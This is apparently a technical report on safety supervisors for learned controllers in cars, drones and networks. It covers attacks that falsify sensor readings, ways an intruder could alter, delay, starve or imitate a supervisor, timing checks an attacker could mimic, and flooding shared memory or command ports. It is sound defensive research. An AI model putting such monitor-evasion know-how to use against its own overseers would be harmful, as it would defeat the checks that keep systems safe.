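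The attack requires exact knowledge of how the network behaves to leave no detectable trace. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1 per cent, the attack left a trace in 92 per cent of trials, and when it was wrong by half a per cent, the attack left one in 76 per cent. Imperfect knowledge therefore hinders the attacker, but a designer can't rely on it.

With ordinary random noise, the "only if" half of the theorem still holds, because adding the same noise to two identical sets of readings leaves them identical. The "if" half holds only with some probability, because the noise may occasionally be large enough to mislead the monitor.

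### Watching only the quantity that matters

A supervisor may need only one quantity from the state, such as the load in the cell that serves a hospital. In that case, errors that an attacker can hide in the rest of the state do no harm.

In the six-cell model, a supervisor that must protect every cell can withstand one corrupted channel. It can withstand two if the safety requirement covers only one cell, or two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three if the requirement covers only the total load. Requirements covering three cells brought no gain. Al-Eryani also tried 32 network layouts and found that limiting the requirement to the total load helped in 78 per cent of them, but never when the cells formed a chain.

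*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar effect in a model vehicle moving on a flat surface. Two sensors measure each coordinate of its position and two measure each component of its velocity. One corrupted sensor can leave the position in doubt, because there are only two readings to compare. The velocity can still be determined, because changes in position provide further evidence about it. The designer can therefore guarantee in advance that the vehicle will obey a speed limit, but not that its position will stay within a boundary.

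This doesn't help much with emergency braking, for which the supervisor needs the distance as well as the speed. *Distributed control under compromised measurements* (2020), a study of vehicles driving in a convoy, avoids the difficulty by assuming that each following vehicle has a secured radar or camera that measures its position and speed relative to the vehicle in front. A vehicle can use those measurements to keep its distance, even though they don't determine where the convoy is on the map. For a braking supervisor, however, assuming that the distance sensor is secured means assuming that the attack can't happen.

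### Channels out of the attacker's reach

In the results so far, the attacker can corrupt any channel, but some channels in the network model are harder to reach than others. Someone with a few phones can influence the reports that phones send but can't alter a counter inside a base station. The table gives the number of corrupted channels that the six-cell network can withstand, first when the attacker can corrupt any channel and then when the attacker can corrupt only the six phone-based channels.

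| Trusted counters | Any channel may be corrupted | Only phone-based channels may be corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the number rises from two to six because the counters alone determine the state, so the monitor could ignore the phones. With two counters, the monitor still depends on the phones for part of the state, so knowing that the counters are sound does not help.

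The position of the counters matters as well as their number. In one comparison, the network could withstand two corrupted channels when its two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when the counters were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns against generalising from this, because another layout could give the opposite result. Engineers have to calculate the effect of position for each system.

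Dividing channels into trusted and untrusted is also crude, because a base station may correctly compute an average from figures that an attacker has influenced. Al-Eryani therefore also considers limits on how far an attacker can shift each channel. In one configuration, the supervisor could still work normally if an attacker shifted all six phone-based channels by up to about 13 per cent of the deviation that counts as overload.

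Checking that components agree does not replace a trusted channel, because corrupted data can mislead them all consistently. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their messages matched what the others expected. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when corrupted measurements misled all five consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network left the safe set.

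A car's closest equivalent to a trusted counter is its wheel-speed sensor, which Yang and Lv note may require physical access to corrupt. But that sensor doesn't measure the distance to an obstacle. The sensors that do can all be influenced from the street, unlike a counter in a locked base station.

### Acting on every possible state

If the readings fit several states, the supervisor can check all of them instead of choosing one. Al-Eryani's set-valued monitor computes every state consistent with the readings and the assumed maximum number of corrupted channels. If any of these states is outside the trigger set, the fallback takes over.

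The next table applies this to the example car at 15 m/s, with sensors that are perfectly accurate unless an attacker has corrupted them.

| Distance readings (m) | Assumed maximum of false readings | Possible distances (m) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 80 | 1 | 20 or 80 | Brake |
| 20, 80, 80 | 1 | 80 | Drive on |
| 20, 80, 80 | 2 | 20 or 80 | Brake |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 2 | 20 or 80 | Brake |
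| 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 2 | 80 | Drive on |

As long as the assumed maximum is correct, the true distance is always among the possible ones, so the supervisor can't miss the lorry, even with two sensors. The third sensor lets the car keep driving when one reading is falsely short.

Al-Eryani reaches the same conclusion for measurements with a bounded amount of noise. The set-valued monitor keeps the system safe however poor its sensors are. Sparse observability determines how much availability remains, meaning how far the learned component can go on working without needless takeovers. Al-Eryani's condition for availability is

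γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀)

Here v bounds the noise, and γ measures how strongly a difference in the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the readings after the worst 2q channels are removed. The monitor takes over at level τ, and the designer wants no takeovers below a lower level, τ₀. If γ is zero, an attacker can make the range of possible states so wide that the fallback stays in control permanently.

If a car has three distance sensors, each accurate to within half a metre, and at most one gives a false reading, that reading can make the shortest possible distance up to one metre less than the true one. The car may then brake at 27.25 metres instead of 26.25, which is less than a tenth of a second early. With two sensors, a false reading can shorten that distance by any amount. The attacker can no longer hide a lorry, but one false reading of 20 metres is enough to stop the car on an empty road.

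In the network simulation, the set-valued monitor took over at step 13, before the load had reached 60 per cent of the limit. A more conservative monitor, set to take over as soon as the possible states disagreed, did so at step 5. An ordinary estimator that fitted a single state to all the readings also took over in time, at step 14, but it has no guarantee against other attacks.

One version of the set-valued monitor failed because it calculated the possible states at the start of its series of readings but didn't project them forward to the present. As a result, it took control two steps after the network had left the safe set. The same error could occur in a car's monitor. If the monitor takes ten readings a second and needs four of them, the first is 0.3 seconds old when the last arrives. At 15 m/s, the car travels 4.5 metres in that time.

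A filter can use the same idea without a full takeover. In a simulation by Tan and colleagues, an attacker corrupted three of the vehicle's eight sensors, which left four states the vehicle could be in. The filter chose commands that were safe in all four. Such commands don't always exist, since a command that is safe in one state may be dangerous in another.

The designer still has to choose the maximum number of false readings to plan for. If the designer of a three-sensor car plans for one, an attacker who falsifies two can hide the lorry. If the designer plans for two, any single sensor can stop the car. A compromise is to slow to 7.5 m/s when one sensor detects an obstacle and to brake fully when two do. An attacker who hides a lorry from two sensors could still cause a collision, but if the third detects the lorry early enough, the car hits it at half the speed and with a quarter of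 the energy.

### What carries over to cars

The argument from identical readings applies to any machine. If a clear road and a blocked one produce the same data, no supervisor that relies only on that data can brake for the blocked road and drive on along the clear one. The numbers, however, come from one small network, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms generalize.

The positive results are harder to transfer because they require an accurate model with a fixed set of quantities. On a road, obstacles appear and disappear, and a pedestrian may turn round. A car has to establish that three distances belong to the same object before it can compare them. The corrupted channels may also change as the car drives past an attacker's equipment, whereas Al-Eryani's theorem assumes that they stay the same.

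Even in the network, small modelling errors can change the calculated number of tolerable false channels. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from recorded data, an error of about 0.14 per cent raised the number from one to three, although the network was no safer. The number rose because states that were truly indistinguishable differed by a tiny amount in the estimated model. Engineers should therefore count two states as distinguishable only if the difference between them exceeds a stated minimum.

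Computing time is a further limit. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that one way of finding every possible state requires checking every set of sensors that an attacker might have corrupted. With three corrupted channels out of eight, there are 56 sets, but with ten out of 30 there are about 30 million. Al-Eryani found a faster way to calculate how many corrupted channels a design can withstand, which took about three minutes for a network with 503 channels, but this is a design-stage check and doesn't estimate the state while the system is running. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a logic solver to find the state and identify the corrupted sensors, and demonstrates it on a simulated ground vehicle. The search is trivial for a car that only compares three distances.

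None of these results comes from a road car. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled machines, calls robust performance under attack a major research challenge for autonomous vehicles. The closest physical test used a drone. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) programmed it to fly a circuit inside a square six metres across while they corrupted one of its position measurements in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in three of the four cases. A filter that allowed for every possible state brought it back and kept it inside.

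The researchers introduced the false values in software, without interfering with the sensors. The drone's two sets of measurements were also copies of a single estimate, so the test did not show how well the method works with two real sensors that disagree slightly. When the filter can't find a command that is safe for every possible state, it commands the drone to stop moving. A drone can then hover inside its boundary, but a car at 15 m/s needs another 26.25 metres of clear road to stop.

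## Separating the supervisor from the component it supervises

An attacker who can't falsify the distance to a lorry may still be able to stop the supervisor from acting on it. Such an attack would most likely start on the learned component's own computer. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out that neural networks usually run on a large operating system such as Linux, with large software frameworks that were not written to safety or security standards. Designers should therefore put that computer and all its software outside the trust boundary, and make sure the supervisor still works when an intruder controls them.

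### What separation has to prevent

From the learned side, an intruder could interfere with the supervisor in four ways:

- Alter it, for example by overwriting the braking deceleration stored in its memory.
- Delay it. At 15 m/s, a brake command that arrives 0.2 seconds late costs 3 metres.
- Starve it of processor time or memory access, so that it stops running properly.
- Imitate it, by sending the brakes a message that looks like the supervisor's.

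de Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, accordingly counts a component as trusted only if engineers have both verified it and protected it. Memory protection prevents an intruder from altering the supervisor, but a correct command can still arrive at the wrong time. The remedy in de Niz's design is a timer that the untrusted side can't touch. Suppose the brakes need a command every 100 milliseconds and the trusted software takes 5 to produce a safe one. It waits for the learned component's command until 95 milliseconds have passed, and then sends its own.

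### Processes, containers, hypervisors and separate chips

Common ways of separating two pieces of software differ mainly in what the two still share. A process is a program that the operating system keeps apart from other programs. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system and limits on what they may use. A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that runs several operating systems on one computer, each in its own virtual machine.

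| Supervisor runs in | Operating-system kernel | Memory | Power and clock | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate process | Shared | Shared, divided by the kernel | Shared | Usually shared |
| A container, or outside the learned component's | Shared | Shared, with limits on size | Shared | Usually shared |
| Its own virtual machine | Separate | Same memory chips, fixed portions | Shared | Can belong to one side |
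| A separate chip | Separate | Separate | Separate only if designed so | Separate only if designed so |

In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) showed that a program confined to a container could still crash a small drone by overloading shared memory. They gave the container, which held the untrusted software, one of the computer's four processor cores and ran a trusted controller outside it. In flight, a program in the container began reading and writing memory as fast as it could. It stayed within its own core and its own portion of memory, but it used up the capacity of the shared connection to the memory chips. The drone drifted and soon crashed. Nothing else was running in the container, so the trusted controller must have been flying the drone. When the researchers limited how much memory traffic each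 core could generate, the drone wobbled and then steadied itself.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not break out of the container. That is a large assumption for a car, because one exploitable flaw in the shared kernel could expose everything running on it.

With a hypervisor, an intruder who takes over the learned side's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor itself, which is a much smaller piece of software. The hypervisor can also assign each side fixed cores, memory and devices at start-up. *Jiao* (2026) reports that this kind of isolation made the timing of a controller running 1,000 times a second much more regular. This matters because learned models often compete with a vehicle's other functions for computing resources, as *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (2026) notes. Both virtual machines still share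 the same memory chips, so the hypervisor also has to ration memory traffic.

A separate chip removes that competition. A cheaper option is a "safety island", a set of dedicated cores that supervise the main processor from the same chip. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes both safety islands and lockstep, in which two identical cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. Lockstep detects a random fault in one core, but it doesn't separate a supervisor from the component it supervises, and it would not detect an intruder's code because both cores would run that code identically.

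A supervisor on a separate chip may still share a power supply with the learned component's computer, so one electrical fault can disable both. It may also get its lidar data through that computer, where an intruder can change the distances before the supervisor receives them. The lidar should therefore connect directly to the supervisor, which can pass a copy of the data to the learned component.

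### S3A and the timing of a controller

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes an early version of the separate-chip design, built to protect industrial machines after the Stuxnet malware had sabotaged one. The test machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart has to keep upright. The main controller ran on a Linux computer, while the fallback controller and the switching logic ran on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The sensors and motor were connected to the FPGA, so an intruder with full administrative rights on the computer could still send commands, but the FPGA controlled whether they reached the motor.

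The FPGA also measured how long the main controller took to compute each command. This normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7. To simulate an intrusion, the researchers added a loop of pointless arithmetic to the controller's code. Even the shortest loop pushed the computation time past the limit, so the FPGA detected it within 5.7 microseconds and handed control to the fallback.

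For comparison, they simulated an attacker who sent the motor its maximum voltage, with the FPGA watching only the pendulum's movement. Detection took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (A table in the same work gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 a second take 100.)

The timing check is an early warning. At 15 m/s, a car travels only 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds, and a correct takeover rule already allows for the delay in its own checks. The timing check lets the supervisor remove an intruder who hasn't yet done anything dangerous, instead of waiting until the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set.

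The timing check would be hard to apply to a large neural network. Mohan and colleagues used a simple controller, with interrupts switched off and a core reserved for it, and traffic on the connection to the FPGA still made a few normal cycles run much longer. Nesti and colleagues note that networks running on graphics processors have highly variable delays. The accepted range would therefore have to be wide enough for an intruder's code to run within it. The monitored computer also sent the timing messages itself, so an intruder who could reproduce the normal timing would pass the check. The FPGA would still have checked the pendulum's movement, but only for dangers the designers had anticipated. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that Stuxnet's alternation between very high and very low motor speeds would get past a monitor that wasn't designed to detect it.

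### The pendulum and the rover

Nesti and colleagues put the supervisor and the component it supervises on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor called CLARE. They tested the design on two machines, each with a neural network as the main controller.

The first was a pendulum on a rotating arm. The network ran under Linux with three processor cores and 2 gigabytes of memory. The monitor, switch and fallback ran under a small real-time operating system with one core and 256 megabytes, and only that side had access to the sensors and the motor. The monitor checked every 2 milliseconds whether the pendulum was inside an estimated recoverable set and whether the network's commands were arriving on time. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum close to upright before the network regained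 control. The control task ran every 4 milliseconds, so the fallback should have taken over within a few milliseconds of the pendulum leaving the set.

To save computing time, the monitor checked the pendulum's current state rather than the state the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires predicting that next state. They relied instead on their estimate of the recoverable set being smaller than the real one, and had no failures in their experiments.

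The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor with two bends. The supervisor's side controlled the lidar and the motors, and the network's side had the camera and the internet connection. As the rover got closer to a wall or an obstacle, the supervisor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

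They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands from outside, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the supervisor cut its speed in the bends and wherever it came too close to a wall. The rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

This experiment tested the takeover rule well but did little to test separation. Nesti and colleagues concede that the simulated attack might not count as a proper cyberattack, because they had built in the speed multiplier themselves. The simulated attacker changed the commands but did not try to break through the hypervisor, exhaust the shared memory or flood the channel between the two sides. The evidence for isolation therefore comes from CLARE's design, which divides the processor's cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each side.

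### Restarting from clean software

When the supervisor takes over, the intruder loses control, but the intruder's code stays on the computer. Restarting the computer from a clean copy of its software can remove that code. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) made such restarts the main defence, so that a machine could stay safe without a second computer or anyone detecting the attack.

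The design adds a small timer, isolated from the processor except for one connection through which software can set it. When the time runs out, the timer restarts the processor, which loads its software from read-only memory. All outside connections stay off while a trusted fallback steadies the machine and other trusted software calculates when the next restart must happen. That software then sets the timer and reopens the connections. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder who gets in after the connections reopen can't postpone the next restart.

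The calculation assumes that an intruder takes full control the moment the connections open. The next restart must come early enough that, whatever the intruder does, the machine is still in the safe set when the reboot finishes, and the fallback can return it to the recoverable set while keeping it in the safe set. If no such time exists, the connections stay closed and the fallback keeps control for longer.

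The main controller's availability depends on how quickly the machine can become unsafe. For a heated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30°C, the interval between reboots could be as long as 6,235 seconds, and the main controller was available 99.9 per cent of the time. For a laboratory model of a helicopter, the longest interval was 1.23 seconds and the reboot took 0.39 seconds, so the main controller was available only 64.3 per cent of the time.

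A moving car is more like the helicopter. In this design, the brakes and motor keep following the last command during a reboot. Suppose the reboot takes four seconds and the intruder's last command to the example car was to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car travels 76 metres and reaches 23 m/s before the fallback gets control, then needs another 56 metres to stop. Even if the restart began at once, the car would need 132 metres of clear road. An intruder who can also steer could make the car hit something in the next lane much sooner.

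A car therefore needs a separate fallback to control it while the learned component's computer restarts. In *Guardauto*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how long this kind of recovery can take. They divided the Autoware driving software into nine virtual machines and containers on a workstation, and fed it recorded road data. When a part crashed, or an attack exhausted its memory, the system started a replacement. This took 4.64 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel about 70 metres. They estimated that recovery would take about 0.65 seconds if the replacement was already running.

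Restoring only a configuration is much faster. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a model car moving at 0.33 m/s detected altered software within 0.030 seconds by comparing the software's digital fingerprint with the expected one. It restored the trusted version in 0.002 seconds and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later.

A restart is useful only if the software it loads is clean. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) examined a widely used framework for satellite software and found that a restart could reload compromised code, settings or saved data without any independent check. A restart's usefulness also depends on what triggers it. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) distinguishes restarts on a timer from restarts after a crash. An intruder who doesn't crash anything can avoid crash-triggered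 restarts indefinitely.

Restarting a system does not remove the weakness that let an intruder in. Restarting every 20 minutes prevents an attack that takes an hour to prepare after each boot, but an attacker who needs only one minute can repeat the attack after every restart. Abdi and colleagues constructed an example in which regular restarts made damage more likely for part of the time, because they kept returning the system to its most vulnerable period.

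The obvious time for a robotaxi's routine restart is whenever the car parks. After a takeover, the car should stop first, and the learned component should regain control only after the supervisor has confirmed what the computer loaded.

### How attackers reached a Jeep's brakes

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over the internet (*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, 2015). The car had a barrier between its connected electronics and its brakes, but no learned driver and no supervisor of the kind discussed here.

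Researchers who hacked a Fiat Chrysler car got in through its entertainment unit, which had a mobile connection. A gateway chip kept that unit from sending messages directly to the network that links the brakes, steering and engine. But, as Miller (2019) explains in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, the gateway accepted new software without checking where it came from, so the researchers replaced its software with a version that passed on any message they liked. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), they could stop the engine and apply or disable the brakes at low speed, and could at first steer only in reverse. Miller writes that further research gave them control of steering and braking at speed.

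eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) reported that Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company also had the mobile network block remote access to the affected systems, which protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the update. It said it knew of no real attack on its vehicles.

The gateway was a separate chip, so separate hardware isn't enough if the untrusted side can rewrite the gateway's software. Miller thinks he and Valasek would probably have stopped after taking over the entertainment unit if the gateway had checked its new software. A later attack on a Tesla Model S exploited the same weakness, and Tesla then added the check.

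The Jeep also had no way to detect the attack. Miller and Valasek attacked it hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, and it never reported a problem to the manufacturer.

### Updates, diagnostics and the off switch

The gateway did not check for a digital signature, which proves that an update comes from whoever holds a secret key. The manufacturer of a supervised car should use one key to sign updates to the learned component and another for the supervisor. It may retrain the driving network every month, so many people and machines will handle the learned component's key. The supervisor's software rarely changes, so its key can stay in a safe. The supervisor should also reject older versions of its own software, because a version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature.

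A signature is usually checked at installation, so the check can miss an intruder who arrives later. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) raises this objection to a scheme that restores a control unit's old software only if the installation checks fail. The supervisor therefore has to check its software again at every start. Mohan and colleagues go further and rule out remote updates to safety-critical systems. They also suggest putting the trusted logic in a chip that nobody can reconfigure, although correcting a mistake in the logic would then require replacing the chip.

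Attackers can also get in through diagnostic equipment. Manufacturers can't simply remove this route because, according to an article in the magazine ;login: (2015), the law requires cars to have an interface to their internal network. *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* (2019) describes how flaws in a central gateway let researchers trigger diagnostic functions remotely without authorisation. A supervisor can let a mechanic's device read its fault records at any time, but it should accept commands that change anything only when the car is parked and a technician is inside, the same conditions that apply to new software.

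People sometimes have a good reason to disable the supervisor, for example to test the brakes in a workshop. It is safest if doing so also disables automated driving. If the learned component's commands can reach the brakes only through a working supervisor, a person has to drive the car whenever the supervisor is off. Uber's test car did the opposite, turning off its factory-fitted emergency braking when the experimental driving system started.

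The supervisor also needs a way to shut off the learned component that the component can't block. A software request isn't enough, because an intruder who controls the component can ignore it. Abdi and colleagues wired their timer to the processor's restart pin, so no software on the processor could prevent a restart. A car's supervisor could use a similar wire to hold the learned component's computer in reset, or a relay to cut its power, while the fallback system applies the brakes.

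The supervisor also has to receive commands from the learned side, so an attacker can target it through the channel between them. In another test by Chen and colleagues, a program in the container flooded the port where the trusted side received commands. The drone flew in widening circles until the monitor detected its tilt, closed the port and switched to the fallback. The pendulum's channel avoided this problem because it held only the latest message, so no backlog could form. For a car, each message could consist of a requested acceleration, a steering angle and a sequence number. The supervisor would discard any message that was the wrong length, outside the physical range or out of date. Passing the supervisor richer information, as in Synergistic Simplex, adds code that must be checked and gives an attacker more ways to mislead it.

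Wiring matters more than message format in preventing the learned component from imitating the supervisor. On a network where every unit receives every message, it may be impossible to determine which unit sent the brakes a command. If the learned component is wired only to the supervisor, and only the supervisor is wired to the brakes, every command that reaches the brakes comes from the supervisor.

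### The cost, and whether a secure supervisor can drive well

A second computer adds weight, takes up space and uses power, so Nesti and colleagues preferred to run both sides on one chip with a hypervisor. But the rover's supervisor needed two of the four processor cores, and the team had to reassign the network and USB ports several times before both sides had the devices they needed. Restart-based designs save the most hardware. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes a design that protects a machine against failures of its whole software system with a single hardware unit. But *Chameleon* (2026) argues that rebooting after every attack makes a machine unavailable for long periods, so an attacker who keeps trying can keep a car out of service.

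The added delay is negligible for a car. In *Guardauto*, isolation raised the average delay of a position message from 0.38 to 0.61 milliseconds, and a car at 15 m/s moves about 3 millimetres in the extra 0.23 milliseconds. Machines that must react faster can tolerate less delay. The pendulum's network had to answer within 4 milliseconds, and its slowest answer took 3.98, including communication between the two sides.

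Maintenance is probably the larger cost over a car's life. The manufacturer has to maintain two operating systems, two update processes and any hypervisor, and test each change on one side against the other.

One objection to the whole approach is that a supervisor simple enough to secure may be too simple to drive well. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their drone's trusted controller too basic to avoid obstacles. Mohan and colleagues give the usual Simplex answer, that the trusted part only has to keep the machine safe. That is convincing for a pendulum, but a car whose trusted controller can only brake in its lane may be in danger on a freeway.

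A more capable fallback gives designers more software to secure. The pendulum's trusted side was a small real-time system. The rover's trusted side had to read a lidar and drive motors, so Nesti and colleagues gave it a reduced version of Linux and a robotics framework whose behaviour sometimes surprised them. A fallback that can pull over would need even more software.

One solution is to build the supervisor in two layers. A separate chip with its own lidar connection enforces only the stopping distance, and a virtual machine on the main computer runs the software for pulling over. *CyFence* (2025) similarly recommends a backup controller with no network connection. The chip has to check the pull-over software's commands as strictly as the learned component's. An intruder who breached the hypervisor could then make the car pull over badly or stop it from moving, but would still have to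 get past the chip to drive it into a lorry that the lidar had detected in time.

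## Testing the combination and arguing that it is safe and secure

The example car's supervisor depends on figures its designers assumed, such as brakes that slow the car at 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second. Tests have to confirm these figures for each part and then for the whole car. Good results for one part aren't enough because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a model's strong benchmark scores don't establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

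The National Academies advise that a separate team do the testing and collect its own data. If the developers have no images of a lorry lying on its side, tests that reuse their images won't reveal the gap.

### The fallback and the monitor on their own

Testing starts with the fallback, because the recoverable set depends on what the fallback can do. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, calls for engineers to verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might start it. Engineers can't drive a car through every such state, but they can simulate most of them and check the simulation with track runs at the edge of the recoverable set.

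Suppose the car brakes at only 5.5 m/s² in the worst dry-road run, with a full load and worn tyres. The stopping distance from 15 m/s is then about 28 metres instead of 26.25. The engineers must either raise the threshold by 1.7 metres or limit the car to about 14.4 m/s.

Next, the team tests the monitor on a bench, using measurements for which the team knows the right response. The most informative cases are just on either side of the distance at which the monitor should take over. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car is travelling at a constant 15 m/s, the monitor should leave the learned component in charge when an obstacle is 28 metres away and take over at 27.7 metres. The team also supplies late, frozen, missing or physically impossible data, because Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor confirm its inputs are valid and trusted.

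### Faults in the learned component

The team then connects the learned component and makes it fail on purpose. For example, the team can delete an obstacle from the component's output, freeze its commands or set them to full acceleration. The team should also test the separation between the component and the supervisor by trying, from the component's computer, to alter, delay or imitate the supervisor or starve it of resources. The rover experiment didn't include this test.

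To find out how many crashes the supervisor prevents, the team has to run the same hazard with and without it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, did this in the CARLA simulator, with a neural network driving and a conventional lidar monitor that could brake. They let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded its actions. Then they replayed those actions with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They counted any earlier alarm as false.

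On a new drive of the route, a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The replay avoided this problem, but it also couldn't show whether a false alarm would cause a crash. A complete test therefore needs additional runs in which every alarm takes effect and another car follows behind.

### False measurements in a closed test environment

Tests with falsified measurements can start on the bench, where the team changes values in recorded data. Physical tests should take place on a closed track with no other traffic and a safety driver who can always brake.

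The team should base its tests on what the supervisor is designed to withstand. If it is meant to withstand one false reading from three distance sensors, the team falsifies each sensor's reading in turn, making the obstacle seem further away in some runs and closer in others. The car passes if it always brakes in time for a real obstacle and never stops on an empty road. The team should then falsify two readings at once. The supervisor isn't designed to withstand this, but the operator needs to know whether the car would stop or drive on.

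Wolschke and colleagues derive such tests from safety goals. For each goal, such as stopping before an obstacle, they look for threats that could violate it and write an attack description for testers. They then go through their list of threats to make sure each has either a test or a written reason for not having one. Their tests range from checking that each defence works as specified to giving an expert team one target and letting it choose how to attack. A literature survey they cite found little security testing driven by safety goals.

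### The time from hazard to braking

Wolschke and colleagues also borrow an idea from the safety standard ISO 26262, which limits how long the system can take to respond before a fault causes harm. For the example car, the limit is half a second. This time has to be measured from when the obstacle reaches the boundary to when the brakes have built up force, so timing the software alone isn't enough.

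The slowest run matters more than the average. Suppose 99 runs take 0.45 seconds and one takes 0.7. The average is still about 0.45, but in the slow run the car travels 3 metres too far and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s (22 km/h). The team should repeat the measurement while the learned component's computer is overloaded, because an intruder would choose that moment to attack.

### What to report, and what counts as a pass

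The pass marks in this table are invented for the example car.

| Measure | How to count it | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed takeovers | Hazards in which the car still crashes, including those where it brakes too late | None in 3,000 varied hazards |
| Needless takeovers | Number per 1,000 hours of ordinary driving | No more than one |
| Delay | Slowest time from hazard to braking, under heavy computer load | 0.5 seconds |
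| Behaviour after takeover | Closest distance to the obstacle and the follower, place and length of the stop | No contact, and no stop on a railway crossing |

If the supervisor handles 3,000 independent hazards without a miss, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 hazards of the kind tested. Testing it on 3,000 versions of the same parked lorry would establish much less, because those hazards are not independent.

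The rate of needless takeovers needs to be stated per hour, because a rate per check can look deceptively small. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, up to 1 per cent of checks raised a false alarm. At ten checks a second, 1 per cent would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may give more false warnings, but on a public road each needless stop can cause a collision.

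### Why every update needs a new test

Terrosi and colleagues tested five versions of their network, saved at successive stages of training, in 2,400 scenarios each, and did not change the monitor. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road and no monitor, the second version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.51 times, so further training had removed about a quarter of the crashes. With the monitor switched on, however, the fifth version crashed 18 per cent more often than the second, because the monitor prevented only 60 per cent of the fifth version's crashes, compared with 75 per cent of the second's.

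An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network creates 100 hazards in a million kilometres. Of these, 90 are stationary obstacles, which the supervisor always catches, and 10 are closed lanes, which it never catches, so the car has 10 accidents. After retraining, the network creates 10 obstacle hazards and 15 closed-lane hazards over the same distance. The total number of hazards has fallen by three quarters, but the number of accidents has risen from 10 to 15.

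The simulated cars were far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common. But the effect limits one of the main attractions of runtime assurance. After retraining, the proof that the supervisor enforces its rule still holds, but the estimate of how many crashes it prevents is no longer valid. Reusing the second version's figure for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over four traffic levels.

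The team can automate most of the sequence. After a change to the network, the team needs to redo the paired runs and recount both kinds of error, but does not need to repeat the track tests of the brakes. The whole sequence has to be repeated if the supervisor changes.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, as a good example of this approach.

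The example car's main claim might be that it won't hit a stationary obstacle in its lane at up to 15 m/s in clear, dry weather, whatever the learned component commands. Four further claims support it:

- The fallback stops the car within 26.25 metres. The evidence is the track tests.
- The monitor detects every obstacle above a stated size in time. The evidence is the geometric proof for the lidar detector, plus the bench tests.
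- The learned component can't interfere with the supervisor. The evidence is the wiring plan and the attempts to break through it.
- No more than one distance reading is false at a time. This is an assumption about the attacker, and tests can show only what happens if it holds.

As worded, the main claim doesn't cover fog, a pedestrian stepping into the road or a closed lane. Each needs its own argument or a restriction on where and when the car drives.

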